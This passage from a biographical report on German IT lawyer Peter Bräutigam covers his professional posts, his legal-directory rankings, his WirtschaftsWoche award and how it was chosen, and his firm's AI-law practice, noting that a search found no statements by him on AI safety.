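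The profile marks only the vice-chairmanship at ITechLaw as past, but its latest dated entries are from 2022 and 2023, so some of the other posts may have ended too. Chambers also lists the posts at ITechLaw, DAVIT and DGRI as current, but Bräutigam supplied that part of the entry.

NJW has the widest readership of the journals listed. C.H.Beck has published it since 1947 in association with the German Bar Association and the Federal Bar, according to KIT Library's *Neue juristische Wochenschrift*. The German Bar Association is a voluntary body that represents lawyers' interests, while the Federal Bar is the umbrella organisation of the regional chambers, which every lawyer must join. Co-editors of such a journal usually advise on its direction and leave the weekly work to permanent editorial staff.

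He has also spoken or moderated at several conferences. In 2021 he talked about drafting contracts for gefa, a project to give the German courts common software, and in 2022 he moderated a DGRI panel in Leipzig on digital challenges for corporate governance.

### Rankings and present role

The legal directory Chambers, which bases its rankings largely on interviews with clients and other lawyers, places Bräutigam in Band 1, its highest numbered band, for information technology in Germany. It has ranked him for 19 years. Legal 500, another directory, includes him in its "Hall of Fame" for lawyers the market has long respected. It also publishes anonymous comments collected by its researchers, one of which praises his handling of complex negotiations, "particularly for the public sector".

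The business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche* named him its first "Legal All Star" in the new category of IT law. According to Noerr's *Wirtschaftswoche "Legal All Stars"* (2021), the magazine and the Handelsblatt Research Institute chose the winners in 20 fields. They sent out almost 17,000 questionnaires to ask business lawyers at respected firms for the name of their most renowned competitor. A jury of company lawyers, professors, litigation funders and advisers then discussed the list. Noerr does not say how many lawyers replied. Its profile of Bräutigam lists the award for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

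This method measures reputation among competitors, who know a lawyer mainly from negotiations and disputes. Its results are good evidence that other IT lawyers respect Bräutigam, but weak evidence of how much he knows about artificial intelligence.

He remains a partner in Noerr's Digital Business group. Legal 500 lists his co-authors Thalhofer and Kraul as the current heads of the IT practice and Bräutigam among its other key lawyers. It associates him with complex digital projects, software licences and IT litigation, and another Legal 500 entry calls him a key contact for large outsourcing matters.

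AI is now an ordinary part of the firm's business. Noerr's *Digital Business* advises on complying with the AI Act and on allocating the risks of AI by contract, which is similar to the work Bräutigam has long done on outsourcing. His profile lists the legal implications of AI among his subjects. But Legal 500 mentions Thalhofer, not Bräutigam, for recent work on copyright and the use of AI in software development, and its commentary on the firm's AI team singles out Pascal Schumacher and Marieke Merkle.

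A limited search for statements by Bräutigam on AI from 2023 to 2026 found none on AI safety or alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He may have discussed these subjects in a lecture or specialist journal.
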